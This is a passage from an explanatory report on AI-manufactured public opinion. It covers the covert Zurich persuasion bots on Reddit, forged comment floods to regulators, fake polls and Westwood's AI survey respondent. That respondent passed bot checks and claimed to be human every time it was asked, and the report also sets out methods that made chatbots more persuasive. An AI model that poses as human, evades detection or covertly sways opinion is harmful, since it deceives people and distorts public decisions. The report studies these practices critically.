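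The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding, as the university explained in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The lead researcher received a formal warning. At first the university declined to block publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The archive the moderators released doesn't show which version of the system wrote each comment, so outsiders cannot recalculate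 the rates in the table.

### What a delta measures

A delta has some strengths as evidence of persuasion, since the poster awards it in public, without pay and without knowing that anyone is running an experiment. But it doesn't show how much the poster's view changed. Under the definition used in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), it can mark "a total shift or a substantial adjustment" of the poster's stance. In the Zurich abstract's example, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awards a delta for a comment that raises neglected factors, but doesn't announce a change of sides. A delta also doesn't show whether the new view lasted a week or affected a vote.

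The people awarding deltas had asked for objections on r/ChangeMyView, so they were presumably more willing to reconsider, or at least to be seen reconsidering, than someone who comes across a political argument by chance. Some posters may also not have been people. Jaidka and Ahmed report that forum members questioned whether the researchers could verify that they were dealing with humans.

The experiment also hardly tested crowds of bots, since the 1,532 released comments come from 1,515 threads and a typical poster met one hidden bot among human commenters. The bots faked their identities, and with them the experience that gave an argument its authority, but they did not fake a majority. The Zurich results are therefore evidence about covert persuasion and offer almost no evidence about social proof. They also don't cover the forum's silent readers, who are the main audience for a manufactured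 consensus.

### Awards from bots

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested a much simpler kind of influence. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they selected 2,442 posts and comments on 12 non-political Reddit forums and gave most of the writers a symbolic award worth a dollar. The award came either from an account that called itself a bot or from one that looked human. A short message praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the writer had won a lottery. A control group received nothing. The "human" accounts ran on the same automated procedure as the open bots, so this experiment also used hidden bots. The recipients had not consented to the experiment.

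Recipients wrote private replies to the apparently human accounts significantly more often than to the open bots. Because people were randomly assigned to hear from one kind of account or the other, this is better evidence than Chen's that a human disguise matters. But no type of award made people post more over the next 12 hours, and lottery awards from open bots seem to have made them post less. Recipients' later posts got slightly more votes after moral praise from apparently human accounts, which would have been a small case of contagion, but the effect is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

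These mostly null results don't contradict the Zurich figures, because an award contains no argument and nobody measured political opinions. Oda and colleagues considered adding public comments by GPT-4 but dropped the idea because its drafts were too generic and repetitive. The Zurich system may have avoided this problem by discarding 15 drafts for every one it posted. Oda and colleagues also had trouble staying hidden, since Reddit quietly blocked two of their "human" accounts after six months.

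### From a chat window to a public

In the laboratory experiments, participants faced several agents at once, but they mostly knew or suspected that these were machines. On Reddit, the agents were hidden but acted one at a time. None of these experiments tested the swarm scenario, in which several hidden agents all oppose a person on a political question.

It is also unclear whether the laboratory results understate or overstate the pressure people would face outside the lab. The small groups may understate it, because people resist agents they suspect are machines, and hidden agents would escape that resistance. A swarm could also keep up the pressure for months, whereas Lee and Lee's sessions lasted half an hour. But the results may overstate the pressure because paid participants have to read what the agents write, while a reader at home can scroll past, ask a friend or come across a real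 dissenter. A single dissenter was enough to relieve much of the pressure in both Asch's experiment and Tsuchiya and Baba's.

Researchers could narrow the gap without deceiving people who haven't consented. They could recruit volunteers to a mock social network who agree to some concealment and receive a full explanation afterwards. The researchers would separately randomise whether one account or five present the same arguments and whether those accounts are labelled as AI. They would ask participants what they think and what they believe most others think, both at the time and some weeks later. The answers would show whether the number of accounts has its own effect and whether hiding that they are AI adds to it. Such a trial would still leave out the friends, newspapers and party loyalties that influence people in a real campaign.

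## The 20,000 comments sent to a California air regulator

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles rejected a plan to move homes away from gas heating. The board had received more than 20,000 emails against the plan through a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy, and three of the supposed senders later said they knew nothing about the emails. Unlike the experiments on AI majorities and hidden bots, this case involves a real public decision, but it has no control group, so nobody can observe how the board would have voted without the emails.

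### The plan, the campaign and the vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules for furnaces and water heaters, which emit the nitrogen oxides that form smog. Zero-emission models would have had to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales from 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater sold within those limits, and $500 and $250 beyond them, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,490 premature deaths and 10,200 cases of asthma. Households could still have bought gas appliances, probably at a higher price.

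A coalition that included SoCalGas, the country's largest gas utility, campaigned against the rules and persuaded officials in dozens of cities to oppose them. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a February 2026 Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology, used public records to trace the emails to a separate campaign. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region and generated over 20,000 messages. Most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include SoCalGas's parent company, but he did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

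On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7–5, then voted 7–4 to study milder options. In August Klink said in a sponsored trade-magazine article that the CiviClick platform had "made the ultimate difference".

### How many of the senders were real

The number of emails made the district's staff suspicious, so they asked 172 people whose names appeared on comments whether they had sent them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent the comments, and three said they had no knowledge of them.

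Three out of five is 60%, but five answers are too few to support an estimate. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because 167 people did not reply. The unauthorised share of the 172 comments could be anywhere from about 2%, if all of those people had sent their messages, to 99%, if none had. Somebody angry about a stolen name may be more likely to reply than somebody who clicked "send" months ago, and some people may have forgotten sending a comment. The district drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

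Staff also found an email thanking the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address is weaker evidence of forgery than the three denials, since an advocacy platform might use one address to send messages for people who had agreed to it.

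### The missing evidence of AI

The Los Angeles Times wrote that an AI-powered platform had generated the messages, but that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied using AI tools for the campaign, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients such tools to personalise messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts his denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and did not definitively conclude that AI had written them.

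Politicians soon dropped these qualifications. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) records that by June 2026 State Senator Christopher Cabaldon was citing "at least 20,000 public comments generated by AI" in support of a bill. In *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*, the Star-Telegram corrected a similar claim about emails to air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area. The group behind those emails had hired a company that advertises its use of AI, but the group said its own campaign had used none.

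Consent matters more than authorship here. Forging a comment wrongs the person named on it whether or not a model reworded the letter.

### Did the emails decide the vote?

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink and Clevinger claimed credit for it, but both had services to sell. The district's spokeswoman said she could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board.

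The rules had five votes. One more would have produced a 6–6 tie, which would not normally have been enough to adopt them, so the emails were decisive only if they changed the votes of at least two members. Those members also faced other pressures. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. Their opposition probably mattered to a board that includes mayors, council members and county supervisors. Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, had threatened to sue the district if it penalised gas appliances. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. More than 200 people spoke at the meeting, many of them worried about the cost.

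Board members who opposed the rules also cited cost. Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor, said the rules would penalise people by making household appliances more expensive. But Klink's campaign was about cost too, so the members' stated reasons fit both explanations.

The board also had some warning that the emails were organised. On *Tell SoCal regulators*, a web page where supporters could send their own comments, Earthjustice told readers that the gas industry and its allies were flooding the regulators with opposing comments. Members who knew this could have given less weight to the number of emails.

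The vote was close, so the emails may have mattered, but nothing published so far shows that they decided it. Opposition from dozens of local governments explains the result at least as well. The board can still reverse its decision, but gas heaters sold in the meantime will pollute for years.

### Assisted, forged and invented senders

People use the phrase "AI comments" for at least three different practices.

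In the most innocent case, AI helps a citizen express a view they already hold. Objector, a British service, uses AI to scan planning applications for grounds on which to object and then writes the letters. A couple in Kent built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a conversion near their home. Each letter has a willing objector behind it, so officials are not deceived about who holds the view. They can still be misled into thinking the objectors acted independently if an organiser hides its role and has a model reword one template thousands of times.

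A forged comment carries a real person's name without that person's consent. The three South Coast denials suggest forgery, as do complaints from at least ten people named on the Bay Area emails. Forgery is vulnerable to exposure because the victim can object. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders hadn't written them.

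Invented people can't complain about letters sent in their names. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University describe their 2020 field experiment on how often state legislators reply to invented constituents. Students wrote left- and right-leaning letters on six issues. The researchers trained GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on these letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies.

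Legislators answered the AI-written emails only 2 percentage points less often than human-written ones. Response rates were almost identical on gun control and health. The AI-written emails got slightly more replies on education, though the difference was not statistically significant, and their response rate was about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some contained obvious errors that current models would rarely make, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father.

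Neither the students' letters nor the machine's were ordinary constituent mail, so the experiment compared two kinds of manufactured letter. It shows that a machine could already replace the person writing them. Replies are weak evidence of what legislators believe, and weaker evidence of how they vote. Legislators also received an average of only five emails each, too few to test the effect of a flood of emails.

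### From copied comments to varied ones

The largest known flood of comments came before such models were widely used. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. According to Kreps and Kriner, an astroturf campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million comments, and one college student who favoured it produced 7 million with an automated script. Together these made up about two thirds of the 21.7 million comments the FCC received.

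The comments were easy to spot because only 6% were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total. Some merely swapped synonyms in a standard text. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out that comments from a language model would be harder to identify as coordinated. This is the main thing AI adds to the practice, since scripts could already produce comments in large numbers, but the copies were recognizable.

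### Washington's tax bill and New Mexico's data centre

A simple count of supporters and opponents can still mislead. In early 2026 Washington State's legislature considered a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million. Anyone could register as "pro" or "con" through an online form, and more than 100,000 people appeared to have registered against the bill before a hearing in the state House. The names included Victoria Hunt, a senator who had co-sponsored the bill. A union official who supported the tax found that somebody had registered him as an opponent at 4:32 a.m., according to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026).

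April Berg, the Democrat who chaired the House Finance Committee, said that early checks had found potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries. Her statement, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (Washington State House Democrats, 2026), does not separate fraudulent entries from duplicates, although a duplicate may just be someone who registered twice or two people with the same name. A group that supported the tax said it had confirmed just over 100 forgeries.

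One outside analyst found suspicious entries on both sides. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026) reports that 934 people appeared to register support for the tax during five hours of one night with no repeated names, though about 60 repeats would be normal in a group that size. After removing names that appeared only at night, the analyst counted roughly 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters. That count would still include any forgeries entered during the day, but forgery would have to be enormous to explain a ratio of ten to one. Real opposition was large, since opponents later filed more than 500,000 signatures for a vote on repeal, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot* (2026).

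*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) described the Washington campaign as apparently driven by an AI-backed system. The public evidence of impersonation, duplicates and entries submitted seconds apart is consistent with automation. But registering a position takes only a name and contact details, so it did not require a language model. The legislature passed the tax despite the campaign.

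An official investigation in New Mexico found out much more than the South Coast district did by writing to 172 people. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments* that Attorney General Raúl Torrez's office analysed all 17,419 comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. About 60% were copies of the same letter supporting the permit, sent from some 9,000 internet addresses, and most copies listed out-of-state phone numbers. Another 4,700 comments, mostly against the permit, came from only 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, and several of those officials said they had not authorised them.

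Torrez did not say who was responsible, and 17 addresses could belong to campaign groups forwarding comments for real people. He asked the state's environment department to set the suspect comments aside until it could verify them. All of the patterns he described could be produced without AI.

### Why officials may be easier to mislead than voters

Someone using fake opinion to change an election has to influence thousands of voters, but in the South Coast case influencing two board members would have been enough. A false claim about heaters affects a voter's choice only if she believes it, while an official may change her vote just because she has a false belief about what her constituents want.

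Officials also have little to compare the comments with. When an agenda item usually attracts a handful of emails, 20,000 look like a public outcry. Even if every South Coast email was genuine, the senders made up about one in 850 of the district's residents. Many US agencies assume that comments are legitimate and do no follow-up, according to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*.

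However, besides telephoning the people who wrote to them, officials can hold a town meeting or commission a poll, although polls can be faked too. They also have long experience of organised mail. Senator Bentsen, for example, recognised some as astroturf in 1985. Washington's majority passed its tax even though it drew the most registered opponents in the state's history. Nobody in these cases measured whether officials are easier to mislead than voters. The argument that they are is strongest for small boards that rarely hear from the public.

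### Help for people who seldom comment

Rules against AI in public comment could silence some people the process already neglects. Well-funded groups with specialist staff have long dominated comments on US federal rules, which are often dense and technical. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, asked volunteers to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without. Those who used the model found the task easier, whatever their education, and reviewers rated their comments more highly.

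The model raised the quality of comments, but less educated people did not gain more than others, so the gap did not narrow. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the improvement may still matter most to less educated people, because it could make their comments good enough for officials to take seriously. Lobbyists may also learn to use the tools better than ordinary citizens do.

Participants who used the model did not report understanding the proposal any better, so an official can no longer assume that the sender of a well-argued comment understands the rule. The official may still learn something true from the comment about what the sender wants or how a rule would affect a household, but can learn nothing from a forged comment about the person named on it.

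### The calls for an investigation and California's new law

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate the South Coast emails (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, 2026). The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* reports that 22 state and local officials later asked Bonta and four district attorneys to investigate both those emails and the Bay Area ones. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and no announcement of one seems to have followed. Nobody has established who paid for the campaign or whether it broke the law. The South Coast district has considered checking the comments more aggressively and creating a secure portal for future ones.

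The legislature moved faster, passing Cabaldon's bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law states that AI systems do not count as "persons" under California's laws on public meetings, records and rulemaking. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition had objected that an earlier version created barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), allows people to use AI for their own comments as long as they send no more than an ordinary person might. It forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency, whether that person is real or invented.

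That ban applies only when the deception involves AI. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, the ban would not have covered the South Coast emails, no matter how many were forged.

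## Fake polls and AI survey respondents

Officials can commission polls to check whether a flood of emails reflects public opinion, and citizens can look up polls to learn what others think. Because one poll figure represents millions of people, forging it can mislead people about what others believe without any fake accounts. A fraudster can invent a whole survey or add fake respondents to someone else's. At least two operators invented polls during the American elections of 2026, and neither needed much help from AI. Faking respondents depends far more on AI, but researchers disagree about how common fake respondents are.

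### Median Strategies

In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies posted poll results for three races without interviewing anyone. The results put Francesca Hong more than 20 points ahead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Mayor Karen Bass of Los Angeles about 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, a city council member, and Governor Joe Lombardo of Nevada 5 points ahead. NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a 'Social Experiment'* reports that the three-page Los Angeles release had only one sentence on method. Bass still shared it as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". CalMatters' *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026) reports that the California Post and several local television and radio stations were also fooled.

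The hoax ended when a Los Angeles Times reporter started asking questions. On 17 August the firm admitted making up the results and called the project a "short-term social experiment". Later that week Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, told The Guardian that he had run Median alone, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*. He apologised to the Bass, Raman and Hong campaigns.

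Prakash said he had built the website with AI. Nothing in his reported account suggests that AI produced the numbers, and anyone can make up three sets of percentages without it. In 2010, years before modern chatbots, the blog Daily Kos said that the firm Research 2000 had sold it fraudulent polls. AI helps more with making a fake poll look real. Strength In Numbers' *A troubling trend of fake polls* (2026) warns that AI tools make it trivial to fabricate a poll's paperwork and even its tables of results by subgroup. Prakash concluded that "if you just make it look a bit pretty", a fake spreads rather easily.

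Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) report in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*, for the Associated Press, that the New York Times, the polling site FiftyPlusOne and RealClearPolitics did not add the polls to their databases. The Times and FiftyPlusOne had asked Median for basic information, such as who ran the firm, and got no answer. The Bass campaign defended itself by saying that multiple news outlets had covered the poll, but those outlets were all repeating one release and so counted as a single source.

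The fake poll also reached people who bet on elections. After Bass shared it, the price of a bet on her winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents on Kalshi, a prediction market, and roughly twenty accounts on Polymarket, another prediction market, traded thousands of contracts in her favour. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls had no visible effect on either market. Prakash denied trading on his fake polls, but others might forge polls to profit from such bets.

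### What genuine polls had shown in Wisconsin

Median's Wisconsin poll had Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*. Crowley won by half a point. The fake poll was far off, but the respected Marquette Law School Poll (2026) had found an even bigger gap two weeks before the vote, based on interviews with 407 people who planned to vote in the primary or had already done so.

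| | Hong | Mandela Barnes | Crowley | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquette, 8–16 July | 26% | 15% | not running | 45% |
| Marquette, 22–27 July | 38% | 16% | 7% | 34% |
| The same late-July poll, counting undecided voters who leaned to someone | 46% | 21% | 11% | 14% |
| Result, 11 August | 39.3% | withdrew | 39.8% | – |

Hong led Crowley by 31 points in that poll, with a margin of error of 6.6 points on each share. Her 38% was close to her final share of the vote. She lost her lead because undecided voters and supporters of candidates who later left the race went overwhelmingly to Crowley. The pollster's review, Marquette Law School Poll's *A Look at 2026 Primary Polling in Wisconsin* (2026), points to the changes of candidate, Governor Tony Evers's late endorsement of Crowley, and growing worries about whether Hong could win in November.

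Anyone who believed Median's Wisconsin poll therefore came away with roughly the same belief a genuine poll would have given them. This limits the harm it could have done and also helps to explain why it looked credible. Fake numbers that differ from existing polls could change more minds than numbers close to them, but they also attract more suspicion. Median's Los Angeles poll was surprising because Bass had low approval ratings, and it led to Median's downfall. The trade-off is weakest in races that hardly anyone polls, because readers have nothing to compare a fake with.

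### A fake firm that passed the checks

FiftyPlusOne's head of research, Mary Radcliffe, admitted in August that Median might have got past her if it had invented plausible answers to her questions. Another firm, Wedgewood Polls, had already invented such answers. It appeared in June 2026, and when FiftyPlusOne asked who was behind it, the firm supplied two names and a detailed account of its methods. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) say in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that they independently confirmed that one of the two had worked in polling before. Greene (2026) reports in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that the New York Times asked about the firm's staff, methods and funding, received answers, and cited around 15 of its polls.

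Wedgewood's mistake was to share its raw data. FiftyPlusOne received the file on 15 October, investigated, and asked Wedgewood for comment five days later. Wedgewood then announced that it had fabricated almost everything to show how little scrutiny polls receive, but said that one poll, in Nebraska, was real. It is unclear from these accounts whether AI helped to produce the false data. The two affairs suggest that questions about a firm's background stop only careless forgers. They also suggest that individual responses are harder to fake than a headline figure, because a forger has to reproduce the patterns found in real people's answers, though AI may reduce this difference.

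AI systems helped spread the fabricated figures. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that seven AI and search services quoted a Wedgewood poll in 869 of about 152,000 answers (0.6%) between 24 July and 20 October. The answers were to common questions about 63 races, many of which may not have called for a poll. Copilot quoted Wedgewood polls 298 times, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147 and Gemini 13. The services never cited Wedgewood's own website. They mostly took the figures from sites that collect polls, so voters saw false numbers attributed to respectable sources. The count doesn't measure whether anyone believed them.

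### AI respondents in genuine polls

A pollster's staff can corrupt a genuine survey without any technology. In August 2026 The Public Sentiment Institute admitted moving some respondents in a Florida poll from one candidate to another, whose campaign had paid the firm about $1,500. An outsider without access to the results can try to answer the survey many times as different people. People already do this to collect the small payments that online surveys offer, and language models could let one person do it on a much larger scale.

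*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI system that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built to find out whether surveys could detect AI respondents. "Existential" refers to the survival of the research method, not of humanity. The system ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and received a new age, income, education, home state and other traits for each trial. Westwood gave it the kinds of questions that survey firms use to catch bots and inattentive people. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials, failing about 12.

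The system also claimed to be human every time it was asked directly, as did seven of nine other models. Its answers were consistent with one another. Personas with higher incomes reported higher rents, and an 88-year-old persona with three children reported spending no time at children's sports matches because hers had grown up. Its weaknesses included naming 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which is more than most people could, and refusing to endorse two statements on a scale that measures people's appetite for chaos. Models have improved since, so a similar system would probably do at least as well today.

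Westwood's results show that coherent, attentive answers no longer prove that a person gave them. The results apply most directly to online surveys that almost anyone can join. Marquette drew its July sample from the voter registration list and from a panel that recruits people by postal address. A fraudster can't volunteer for either, though an invited person could still let an AI system answer.

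### How few false answers reverse a lead

Westwood also estimated that adding between 10 and 52 false answers from such respondents would have changed which candidate appeared to be ahead in seven national polls from the 2024 presidential campaign.

The numbers are small because the leads were small. Suppose 1,500 people answer a poll and split 51–49. The leader has 765 supporters and her opponent has 735, so she leads by 30 people. If 31 false respondents join and all choose her opponent, he leads by 766 to 765. In general, with n genuine answers and a share p for the leader, her lead is

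n(2p − 1)

people, and one more false answer than that reverses it.

Those 31 answers make up 2% of the enlarged sample and lower the leader's share by only about one point, from 51% to just under 50%. If a fraction f of all the answers is false and goes to her opponent, her share falls from p to p(1 − f). Lowering it by ten points, to 41%, would take 366 false answers, or almost a fifth of the sample. A few dozen fake respondents can therefore change who appears to be winning a close race, but not make an unpopular candidate look popular.

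Chance alone often changes that headline too. If the whole electorate splits 51–49, an honest random poll of 1,500 people will show the wrong candidate ahead about 22% of the time. Its margin of error is about 2.5 points on each share, so a careful reader would call the race a tie with or without fraud. Many readers and headline writers aren't that careful, so the number of false answers needed to flip a lead reflects how they read polls as much as the poll itself.

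Sustained fraud would be more worrying. Averaging several polls tends to cancel random errors, but not errors that all favour one side. Averaging ten polls of 1,500 people cuts the margin of error to about 0.8 points. If 2% of the answers in each poll are false and favour the same candidate, the average is still off by one point. That would take about 310 false answers across the ten polls, and the pollsters would have to miss them all.

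Getting 31 false answers into a single poll may also take many more than 31 accounts. If a pollster invites 1,500 people at random from a panel of 100,000, each account has a 1.5% chance of an invitation, so a fraudster would need more than 2,000 accounts to expect 31 invitations. The fraudster would need far fewer on a site where members pick surveys from a list. Pollsters also weight their results, counting some people more heavily to make the sample resemble the population, so a false respondent who claims to belong to a group that rarely answers could count as several people.

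### How much contamination researchers have found

Westwood thinks AI fraud is already occurring but says researchers lack a precise measure of it. He cites an estimate by Research Defender, a data-quality firm, that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent. That figure covers every kind of fraud, and pollsters remove some of the fraudulent responses before publishing. He also cites a 2024 survey on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

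*Reply to Westwood*, by five survey researchers (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), argues that this debate conflates three things. The first is a real person asking a chatbot to word an answer. The second is an AI agent completing a survey after somebody gives it a link, which is what Westwood tested. The third is an agent joining a survey panel, building up a believable history and continuing to answer without human help, which would be much harder. Platforms such as Prolific track members' identities, devices and behaviour across many surveys, and Westwood's agent never had to get past those checks.

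The 34.3% who use a chatbot to phrase their opinions can ruin a study of how people write, but they have little effect on a multiple-choice question about whom they'll vote for. The figure doesn't measure how many respondents in an election poll are machines.

Westwood and Samuel Frederick argued in an earlier 2026 exchange with other researchers that AI contamination is "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues reply that the two apparently did not use the established ways to prevent and detect AI assistance, so the rate of suspected cases they reported is probably higher than a typical researcher would see. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code and that the later paper omitted its questionnaire and sampling method.

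The complaint about the code is fair as far as verification goes, but publishing a working tool for survey fraud would be risky. Sharing it privately with other researchers could allow verification while limiting that risk. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and they disclose both interests. They published the letter themselves after the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected it. The letter contains no new measurements, so it doesn't show that contamination is rare.

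In 2025, an AI system could answer many online surveys undetected. No one has measured whether such systems have entered election polls in numbers large enough to matter. Rothschild and colleagues propose testing whether agents can maintain identities on real platforms at a scale that would change results. This is the right experiment, provided that the platforms consent and nobody publishes the contaminated data as genuine.

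### Whether a false poll changes votes

A poll could influence an election in several ways. Voters may support a candidate because she seems to be winning, which is called the bandwagon effect. They may stay at home because the result looks settled. They may also vote strategically, giving up on a favourite who seems to have no chance and supporting someone who has one. Polls may influence donors and candidates as well.

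Some of the best evidence on bandwagons comes from French overseas territories, where, until a reform in 2005, people voted after the media had announced the result from mainland France. *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares elections before and after the change. It estimates that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to back the expected winner. But these voters knew almost for certain that the race was over, so one poll from an unfamiliar firm should have a much smaller effect.

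A fake poll can more easily sway people who vote strategically, because it only has to change their beliefs about who can win. In *An experiment on coordination in multi-candidate elections* (1993), Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues staged laboratory elections in which a majority of voters split between two candidates and disliked a third. The third candidate often won when there were no polls, but polls made it easier for the majority to unite behind one of its two candidates. That helped those voters, but it also means that a fake poll could influence which candidate they united behind.

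Donations also respond to a candidate's perceived chances of winning. Feigenbaum and Shelton (2013), in *The Vicious Cycle*, matched contributions in US presidential primaries with prices on a prediction market. They found that better odds brought in more money, which in turn improved the odds. But in their simulations, this loop was too weak to keep a front-runner ahead by itself. If that holds generally, the boost from one false poll would fade unless something else sustained it.

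The 2026 primaries offer little sign of a strong bandwagon effect. Polls had consistently given Hong a double-digit lead, and on the morning of the vote Polymarket gave Crowley a 3.6% chance of winning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026). Hong finished about one point above her share in Marquette's last poll. In Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, the last eight public polls put Abdul El-Sayed at least ten points ahead, and he won by one point. Nobody knows what would have happened without the polls, but undecided voters didn't rally to the leading candidates in these races.

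Polls may have had more influence on who stayed in the race. Barnes left the Wisconsin primary two weeks before the vote, saying that it had "become very clear who our nominee is going to be", meaning Hong. Governor Janet Mills of Maine suspended her Senate campaign in the spring after weak polls dried up her funding. Median played no part in either decision, since both came before it published anything.

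Mallory McMorrow, who had sought the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan, called her campaign a victim of Wedgewood (Antle, 2026, *New fake polling scandal riles Democrats ahead of midterm elections*). In late June, a fake Wedgewood poll had shown her support falling into single digits. McMorrow says that her fundraising then "dried up" and that reporters began calling to ask about her leaving the race (Greenwood, 2026, *'It's Misinformation'*). Her account fits the research on donations, but it can't separate the effect of one poll from any other problems her campaign had.

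If she is right, exposure came too late to help. Voters who learn that a poll was fake can go back to their first choice only if that candidate is still running. McMorrow withdrew before the August primary, and Wedgewood didn't confess until October.

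## How persuasive AI is in conversation

A chatbot can argue with a voter about an issue directly, whereas fake crowds and fake polls mislead people about what others think. In experiments published since late 2025, typed conversations with chatbots lasting roughly ten minutes changed political opinions more than campaign advertisements did, and AI systems changed them more than elite debaters did. Most of the effect had worn off when researchers checked again months later.

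### How the experiments work

Participants first rate how much they agree with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each person to a chatbot told to argue for the statement or to a control group, which may chat with an AI about something non-political. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' average final ratings.

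The control group matters because people often give a slightly different answer the second time, even if no one has argued with them. If the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group at 50, the effect is 12 percentage points. Everyone could have moved 12 points, or one person in five could have moved 60 while the rest didn't move.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. According to the preprint, fewer than 4% dropped out after being assigned a conversation, and the main results were the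 same when dropouts were counted as not having changed their views.

The researchers compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| What they changed | Gain on the 0–100 scale, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | +3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
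| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in their post-training, when a developer adjusts how a finished model behaves. The second row also describes post-training. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's view, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the highest-scoring one. For a small model that anyone can download, this raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain.

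A campaign or a foreign agency therefore doesn't need the largest models or files on individual voters to get a persuasive chatbot. Personal information added at most one point in every version the researchers tried, and it added little for the Zurich bots on Reddit either.

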